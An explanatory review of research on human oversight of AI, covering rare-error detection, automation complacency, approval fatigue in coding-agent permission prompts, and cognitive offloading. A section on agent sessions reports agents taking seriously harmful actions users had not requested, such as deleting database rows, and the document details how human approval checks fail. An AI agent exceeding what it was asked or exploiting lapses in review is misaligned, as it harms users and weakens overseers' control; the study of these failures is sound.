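People miss rare targets even when they can look at each image for as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search simulated baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and Van Wert later attributed the effect to people giving up the search sooner when targets are rare and wanting more evidence before they say a target is present.

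Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists shared the work, and none reported noticing an inserted case. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, in which half the cases showed cancer and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

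The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), though this difference could be due to chance.

Besides prevalence, the two settings also differed in that the radiologists were treating apparently real patients in one and taking part in an experiment in the other. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic, which would have pushed the result in the opposite direction. They could not have run a cleaner comparison, because radiologists in the clinic would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and no laboratory could ask them to read thousands of normal scans.

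The mammography figures also suggest that sensitivity was lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 by the formula above, than in the laboratory, at about 1.8. Most research doesn't show such a difference. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no consistent change in sensitivity when targets were rare, but the criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Professional searchers were no less affected than novices.

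That average is probably too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, so the results provide little evidence about targets that appear once in a thousand cases.

Caruso and colleagues, who were mainly interested in feedback, found that the criterion shifted considerably more in experiments where participants learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn not to expect one. In some experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants received feedback.

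This seems to conflict with the experiment by Robison and colleagues, in which feedback helped. But their students got a summary score after each block, and one character in six was a target. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of block-by-block summaries on the criterion, although all six estimates came from one publication. For someone checking AI output, each successful look-up works like the feedback after every image. After finding forty claims in a row to be correct, a user may check the forty-first only if it looks very odd.

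### Attempted remedies

Many obvious remedies have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several: using eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, splitting images in half, and forcing people to wait before answering. Having two people search the same images helped in some experiments but not in others.

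The effect disappeared when participants were told to pick out the item that most resembled a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. In practice, that would mean an alarm on every image. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which participants decided whether the item they had picked was really a target.

Showing people more targets has worked better. Wolfe and colleagues gave participants 1,000 simulated baggage images, 2% of which contained a target, and interspersed ten bursts of 40 images, half of which did. Participants received feedback only during the bursts. Their miss rate on the other images was no higher than in the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity was about the same. In two later studies, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists who examine cervical cell samples, bursts also improved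 sensitivity. The benefit fades within a few dozen images.

Becker and colleagues compared two ways of adding targets to a search task, in a single burst or scattered throughout. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 real displays contained one. In the test session, 50 students also saw 50 scattered probe displays, which always contained a T and were followed by feedback. The other 52 saw a single burst of 50 displays with feedback, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than in a control session, with hardly any more false alarms, and searched longer before answering that there was no target.

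In further experiments, participants had to look for both Ts and Os, and probes helped most with the letter they showed more often. Eye tracking indicated that probes drew people's eyes towards shapes like the probed letter rather than making them inspect more of the display. Airports already use a similar method, inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that these images help screeners find real weapons only if the fake and real weapons look alike.

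In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) proposed using one reader instead of two and filling the time saved with catch trials, which are additional images that always contain a target. In their laboratory simulation, the catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

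The participants, young adults looking for letters or blurred discs, knew about the catch trials and their purpose. In the experiment with discs, which were meant to resemble tumours, they found more targets but raised more false alarms. Sensitivity was about the same as with two readers, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only seven pairs of people did the initial searching, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The comparison was also demanding, because the catch trials had to make up for the loss of a second reader.

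Rewards can reduce misses as well. In one experiment that Kunar and colleagues describe, people missed fewer rare targets when they earned money for correct answers and lost it for misses. Kunar and colleagues themselves tried cheaper ways to motivate students searching mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. The researchers told some students, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These students then missed fewer cancers, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling cancers from normal tissue. In another experiment, explaining the medical importance of the task reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers.

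### What carries over to AI output

These experiments used clocks, letters, photographs, luggage and scans. How far their results apply to reading AI output depends on how similar the tasks are. The same problem arises in research on driving. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter identified 18 typical features of vigilance tasks, such as rare signals, frequent background events and long duration, in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (2016). They looked for these features in experiments on drivers' vigilance and could confirm only 36% of them on average.

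As in the vigilance experiments, errors in AI output are rare, and heavy users have to watch for them over long periods. But readers can stop, go back or take a break, whereas Robison's characters vanished after 40 milliseconds. Cabrall and colleagues cite a review that lists self-pacing among the factors that reduce the vigilance decrement, so the decrement may well be milder in reading than in Mackworth's clock test. Motivation may also make a difference. Kunar and colleagues mention research suggesting that the decrement may not occur among professionals reading mammograms in the clinic.

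Letting readers set their own pace protects less against the low-prevalence effect, which appears even when people have unlimited time. Readers can also stop looking early, one of the two changes that Wolfe and Van Wert described.

A baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like, but a wrong date looks just like a right one, so a reader's sensitivity to errors in text depends on what they know about the subject. Suppose 20 of the week's 1,000 claims are wrong, and the analyst can look up only the 100 that seem most suspicious. With a sensitivity of 2, those 100 would include about 15 of the errors. With a sensitivity of 0.5 they would include about four, and with a sensitivity of zero about two, the same as choosing at random. Becker and colleagues' results with Ts and Os also suggest that practice in finding one sort of error, such as invented citations, may do little to help readers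 detect others, such as faulty reasoning.

In breast screening, a false alarm means further tests for a healthy woman, so a remedy that merely makes people readier to raise the alarm does serious harm. An analyst checking text can look things up, so a false alarm takes only two minutes to resolve. Moving from the strict to the neutral criterion in the table would add 140 look-ups a week and catch about seven more errors if the look-ups were reliable. The extra look-ups would take 280 minutes, well over the 200 minutes a week available for all checking. That is about 40 minutes per additional error caught, which is worthwhile if the average error wastes more time than that. Bursts, catch trials and discouraging feedback might therefore be more useful for checking text than for screening patients, even where they leave sensitivity unchanged.

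To test directly whether people miss more false claims in AI-written text when such claims are rare, researchers would vary the share of false claims from 50% to 1%, let participants read at their own speed and look things up, and count false alarms as well as misses. The experiments on letters, luggage and mammograms are no substitute for that test, and Wolfe's figures of 7% and 30% can't be used to estimate how many errors readers of AI text miss. Researchers have directly tested people on a related task, noticing dangerous commands among the actions that an AI agent asks them to approve.

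## Complacency and approval fatigue in supervising AI

A user who approves or refuses an AI agent's requests for permission is supervising an automatic system, as pilots and power-station operators were doing long before chatbots existed. Researchers who studied those jobs identified several ways supervision goes wrong.

### Complacency, bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less because it has usually worked. A pilot whose warning system has reported every engine fault for years may stop glancing at the gauges and miss a fault that the system fails to report.

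A driver who sees a no-entry sign but follows the navigation app into the street shows automation bias, favouring an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. A reminder to look might help the pilot, who never looked at the evidence, but not the driver, who saw it and gave it too little weight.

People who have been watching a system instead of controlling it are often slow or clumsy when they have to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. If an autopilot disconnects in a storm, the pilot may notice at once but still need time to work out what the aircraft is doing.

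Complacency and automation bias can be hard to tell apart. When someone accepts a wrong answer from an AI system, an observer often can't tell whether the person discounted contrary evidence or never looked for any. Researchers have typically studied the two separately, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on both and explains them with a single model based on attention.

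Approval fatigue means approving a system's repeated requests without examining them. It most closely resembles complacency, but unlike a complacent pilot who doesn't check the gauges, a user who clicks "approve" without reading leaves a record each time that looks like supervision.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a process because they regard human operators as unreliable. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

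Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, usually watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, as well as an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over an automated plant must act without that picture, usually when something is already going wrong.

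Citing Mackworth's experiments, Bainbridge concluded that after about half an hour, nobody can keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect failures instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators don't closely watch equipment that has worked for a long time. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log of readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

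Bainbridge also argued that supervising a computer's decisions would be "an impossible task" even for an operator with perfect attention. Engineers install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is also unclear whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree.

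Checking can even reduce performance. In one study that Bainbridge cites, people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

Bainbridge's objection applies better to some uses of AI agents than to others. A programmer can usually pause an agent for as long as it takes to read a command, and could have typed many of the commands. The objection is stronger when an agent takes hundreds of steps in a few minutes or uses methods that its user doesn't know. Bainbridge wrote that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even where this is less efficient.

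### Constant and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

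After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. The study did not compare good automation with bad, so the result may mean that people relax once they think they know how a system behaves.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which occurs even when people have nothing else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. The participants' success also gives reason to be less pessimistic than Bainbridge about monitoring, at least for sessions of half an hour.

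People who work with AI agents usually have other things to do. While an agent edits files, the programmer may be reading documentation or planning the next feature, and each request for permission interrupts that work. *The AI Complacency Model* (Nosrati and Motaghi, 2025) extends the idea of complacency to generative AI. In this model, users who see a system as reliable stop examining its output systematically and rely on rules of thumb. How far they do so depends on their knowledge, mental capacity and available time. The model is theoretical, but an experiment on coding agents has since measured what people approve.

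### The planted-command experiment

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, required users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people use these permission prompts.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text was changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

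Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the planted command and 910 approved it. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the same commands than the testers did.

With this many testers, chance is unlikely to have moved the overall figure by more than about two percentage points. The decline over a session is less certain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures of 17% and 5% come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach fifty of them. If so, the decline partly reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

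Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the result. If all the testers had refused the command as often as those who saw it early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143. Most people approved the command even at the start, so they may have already had a habit of approving prompts, or they may have seen little reason to read them.

The testers had less reason to check carefully than most users, because they were not working on their own projects and would lose nothing if a command deleted everything in the test environment. Under the break-even rule, a check that can't prevent a loss isn't worth any time. Developers protecting their own work might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers were professionals who knew that somebody was judging their performance, which should have made them more careful than usual.

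Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check as the default, and it benefits commercially when customers let the agent work longer without interruption. The company also chose the commands and the comparison. Others in the field find the general conclusion plausible, including the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote in response that "confirmation fatigue is real." His comment is a practitioner's judgement, not a replication. The 13.6% figure is best treated as evidence that approval can fail badly under these conditions, not as an estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work.

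### What a 97% approval rate means

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are complacent. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and makes no mistakes will approve 99.9% of them. Most requests probably are safe. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

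The planted command helps answer this objection because it has a known right answer. A careful user and a careless one may both approve 97% of ordinary requests, but the careful one should refuse a clearly dangerous command. Most testers approved the planted command, which the safety of ordinary requests can't explain.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. In everyday use, people refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless requests at a similar rate, those who saw the dangerous command after a long session barely distinguished it from the rest, since they refused it 5% of the time.

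Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval before starting work. Anthropic interprets this as closer scrutiny, and it does show that users don't simply accept whatever they are shown. But a developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so 39% isn't the share of plans in which users found a mistake. A plan takes longer to read than a single command, but people have more reason to read it because it affects everything that follows.

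Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow practically anything. At some point, 62% of users had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. A company that relies on its developers' approvals may therefore have less supervision than it would infer from the 97% figure, which covers only the prompts that people still see.

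Reading every approval request is not always worthwhile. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, reading each request properly takes ten seconds, and doing so reveals the danger 80% of the time. Users then spend about three and a half hours reading for each danger they catch, which is worthwhile only if the loss they prevent is greater than that. Reading every request makes sense if the agent can reach a company's customer database, but not if it is working in a folder of disposable files.

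Agents do cause damage in real sessions with manual approval. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. An AI model graded the severity. Because flagged sessions are unusual, the share across all sessions would be much lower.

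### How experienced users supervise agents

In the February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users relied less on manual approval but interrupted the agent more often. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

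Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The same figures could have less flattering explanations. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but once approval is turned off, the only way to stop it is to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if the user were paying less attention overall. Anthropic itself suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action.

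Experienced users may also have been willing to let the agent run from the start, because they were unusually enthusiastic. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day.

Interruptions also don't show how many errors users catch. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for them, and the most common, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without stepping in.

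However, users often object after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses coding sessions by real users, who interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back against its response after about 46% of their prompts. They pushed back about as often when "vibe coding," which means having the agent write all the code.

Vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. Users evidently complained about many problems they could see, but a program with a security flaw usually looks and runs like one without. People may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, so the comparison doesn't show how many flaws closer reading would have prevented.

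### Developers' shortcuts

Usage data show what people clicked, but not why. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place in July and August 2025. Nearly all the developers used agents several times a week for professional work.

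The users did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. They also drafted plans with the agent, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show it what they wanted. They rarely watched the agent at work. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only skimmed it.

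Afterwards they reviewed the results, which was harder than reviewing their own code because they hadn't written it. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent quite a while working out how the program was organised. Each correction also created more work, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code while making it. The developers had settled on four shortcuts:

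- **Checking the plan instead of the code.** They assumed that the agent had done what the plan described.
- **Relying on tests.** If the code passed, they treated it as correct.
- **Skimming.** They looked over summaries, file lists or diagrams for anything odd.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer had released a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

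Each shortcut can miss errors. An agent can depart from its plan, and code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Skimming works best for mistakes that are easy to spot. One developer gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, though both could have made the same error.

Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar programming language is the riskiest habit, because developers then check its work least when they are least able to notice a mistake. Asking a colleague who knows the language would be safer.

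Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' shortcuts as satisficing, a necessary adaptation by people who have too much to review, rather than as laziness. They leave open which shortcuts are too risky to accept.

The interviews can't settle that either, because they record what developers said they did, not how many errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review afterwards. The same habits may not work for developers who leave an agent running for hours.

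### Neglect or a better use of attention

Some of the developers checked more carefully when a mistake would be more serious. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff also suggest that less intervention doesn't necessarily lead to worse work. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and staff may have intervened less just because Claude had improved.

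Other evidence fits less well with the idea that users direct their attention where it is most needed. Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That explains the difference but doesn't make it safe, although complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous. In the planted-command experiment, participants paid very little attention to the request that most deserved it.

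The shift away from approving individual actions is reasonable largely when the damage can be undone. A developer who lets an agent edit files and then tests the result can restore the old version if something is wrong, so skipping the prompts does little harm. Deleting a database or leaking a password has to be stopped beforehand, and approval by a user who has seen fifty harmless prompts is poor protection. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. The company would benefit if there were no such rules, but its argument is consistent with what the testers did. Individual approval can still make sense for irreversible actions, because prompts that appear only before those would be much rarer and might get more attention.

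An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends treating an agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate if reviewers approve its actions as a formality. To detect this, the organisation would record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or refuse proposals. It would also insert proposals with important errors, and block any that reviewers approve from taking effect. Such tests need some restraint. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it.

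## Cognitive offloading and uncritical acceptance

A developer who approves a command without reading it has at least been asked to make a decision. Someone who asks a chatbot what to conclude from a set of figures may hand over the thinking as well as the checking. Psychologists call handing over mental work "cognitive offloading". People did it long before AI, and much of it is harmless.

### Why people offload

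*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines cognitive offloading as physical action that changes what information a task requires someone to process, so that the task takes less mental effort. Examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. People also offload onto each other. *Can you help me?* (Armitage and Redshaw, 2024) gives the examples of asking somebody for a reminder and relying on a person with different skills.

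Typing a question to a chatbot fits the 2016 definition of cognitive offloading, but reading an AI summary that appears above search results does not, because the reader did nothing to request it. Both count if offloading is defined more broadly as using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task demands.

Risko and Gilbert explained offloading through metacognition, people's knowledge and beliefs about their own thinking. They proposed that people choose between their own mind and a tool according to how good they believe each to be. Several experiments on memory support this. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) had participants learn word pairs and let them save some on a computer. Participants saved the hardest pairs. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* describes experiments in which people with less confidence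 in their memory set more reminders, however good their memory actually was. If beliefs guide offloading, people who underrate themselves or overrate a chatbot will offload too much.

People's beliefs about their memory don't always affect how much they offload, though. In *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020) gave 159 students three memory tests. They then falsely told one group that it had done worse than almost 80% of other students and another that it had done better than almost 80%, and gave a third group no results. All the students then copied a pattern of coloured squares, which they could either memorise or keep looking back at. The false results changed what students believed about their memory but not how much they offloaded. Yet students with bad results said afterwards that they had offloaded more than students with good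 results said they had. People may therefore misreport their own offloading, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask users how much they depend on AI.

### From a shopping list to a belief

What a user can still check depends on which part of the work they hand over.

A person who writes a shopping list relies on it to remember items. They have already decided what to buy, so they would notice at once if someone had added an item they hadn't chosen.

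A calculator does the arithmetic and produces a number the user didn't know, but the user still chooses what to calculate and can usually estimate the answer. For example, four people splitting a £90 bill will not believe a result of £225 each.

A user who asks an AI to summarize a report leaves both the writing and the choice of points to the AI. If the user has already read the report, the summary is mostly a reminder, much like a shopping list. If not, the user can't see what the AI left out, and the risk depends on how they use the summary. Someone who uses it to decide whether to read the report may still discover a mistake, but someone who presents it to colleagues as the report's findings probably won't.

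Users can hand over their judgement when they ask a chatbot a moral question. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. If she asks what to do and then does it, she has handed over the decision, whereas asking what to consider and weighing the answers herself hands over only part of the work. She can't look up whether the chatbot's verdict is right, so to check it she has to examine the reasons for it, and she knows things about her father that the chatbot doesn't.

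She may also go on believing, years later, that children should overrule frail parents. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading, meaning that a person uses something external to form, maintain or revise a belief. They set three conditions:

- **Uptake.** The AI's output is a real cause of the person's adopting the belief.
- **Formation.** The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
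- **Integration.** The belief lasts and guides the person in other situations.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" group, although their own values might have led them to the cheaper Aldi. If the newcomer had supplied the criteria, by asking for a nearby shop with good prices and quality, the researchers would count this as ordinary cognitive offloading.

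Guingrich and colleagues' definition of belief offloading requires all three conditions, but they later write that the first two may be enough. The conditions also don't cover whether the person evaluated the belief, so someone who learns a fact from a chatbot, confirms it in two textbooks and remembers it for life seems to meet all three. Belief offloading is therefore different from uncritical acceptance. A student who copies a chatbot's answer into a quiz and then forgets it has accepted it uncritically but has not formed a lasting belief. The paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often belief offloading happens.

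### Measuring how much work people hand over

Researchers have usually measured reliance on AI by whether people accept its output. That works for a yes-or-no recommendation but not for a programmer who works with an assistant for an afternoon. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much work the tool saved.

Their software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and divides the session into steps. For each step that involved AI, it estimates the steps an average person would have needed without it. If *n* is the number of steps the person took and *m* is the estimated number without AI, then:

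offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

A programmer who took 12 steps instead of an estimated 20 would score 0.4. If the programmer then spent four more steps checking the result by hand, both counts would rise by four and the score would fall to 0.33.

To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group, while self-reported mental load hardly differed.

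Developers under time pressure also kept a larger share of AI-written code, 15% against 5%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only 20 people in each group, this near miss is weak evidence that the new score is the better measure. The score also counts every step equally, whether it is choosing the program's structure or renaming a file.

The score measures how much work a developer handed to the AI. Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished programs less well, as measured by ten questions about how the code worked. But one cluster of developers with moderate to high scores understood their programs well. They had used the AI to learn about parts of the task that were new to them. A high score therefore isn't necessarily bad, and finding out whether someone thought about the AI's output requires a separate measure.

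### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning an AI does outside the brain. In cognitive surrender, the AI's answer replaces the user's own intuition and deliberation.

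Shaw and Nave contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep reasoning about it themselves. Risko and Gilbert define offloading more broadly, and their definition would include surrender because it also saves mental work. Surrender also differs from satisficing, since a person who satisfices still compares the answer with some standard. Shaw and Nave also regard it as broader than automation bias, a general disposition to depend on AI.

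They tested the idea in three experiments with seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory; 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

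The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation would help. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question. The next table gives the share of questions people answered correctly. Its columns for correct and wrong AI answers include questions on which people chose not to consult the chatbot.

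| Group | No AI available | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

With payment incentives and feedback, people rejected 42% of the wrong answers they had requested from the AI, compared with 20% without them. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. But they still did much worse with a wrong answer available than with no AI. Shaw and Nave changed payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

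In a second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Among those who consulted the AI at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the AI was correct and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% among those without a time limit.

The 80% figure for wrong answers followed overstates the AI's influence, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that many people would have given anyway. A participant who was already going to say 10 cents counts as having followed the chatbot when it said the same. The drop in accuracy is a better guide. In the first experiment, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when people worked alone, although people consulted it on only 53% of those questions. If the AI had no effect on the questions where people didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where they did.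 By that estimate, about a third of the wrong answers people followed replaced a correct answer they would have given alone.

Shaw and Nave also pooled all their data, from 1,372 people, and looked at questions where someone had consulted the AI and it was wrong. They classed 73% of these responses as surrender because the person gave the AI's answer, and 20% as offloading because the person rejected it and answered correctly. In the other 7%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the question wrong. These labels are based on people's answers, not on how they reached them. A participant who studied the chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer for a minute and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, while one who copied a correct answer from it without reading the question isn't counted.

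People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. Participants used the chatbot in a single session and on one type of puzzle, so the experiments can't show whether people would have become warier over weeks of use.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

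Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, but in real life people can decline to answer, and often should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

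Marcoccia and colleagues designed the experiments so that the AI's advice would be wrong. They picked details that rarely appear in online text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. Participants could query the model live in the first experiment, but in all later ones they saw answers the researchers had recorded earlier.

In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. The drop was similar in the first experiment, from 36% to 6%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% across the combined conditions in which participants had no money at stake. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

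The AI group attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so some people must have abandoned correct answers they knew or could have guessed. Asking for the advice made little difference. When the advice appeared automatically, people declined to answer 1% of questions, down from 35%.

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer did not affect their pay. Under these rules, people should answer only if they think they are more likely than not to be right. In the experiment where participants got a reminder of the rules before every question, those with AI declined 8% of questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI declined 41% and got 27% right, for an average loss of about 3 cents.

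In that experiment, money reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the AI group's accuracy from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in three experiments. They conclude that AI changes whether people use their own judgement but not their ability to use it. But the sums were small, and larger ones might have had a greater effect.

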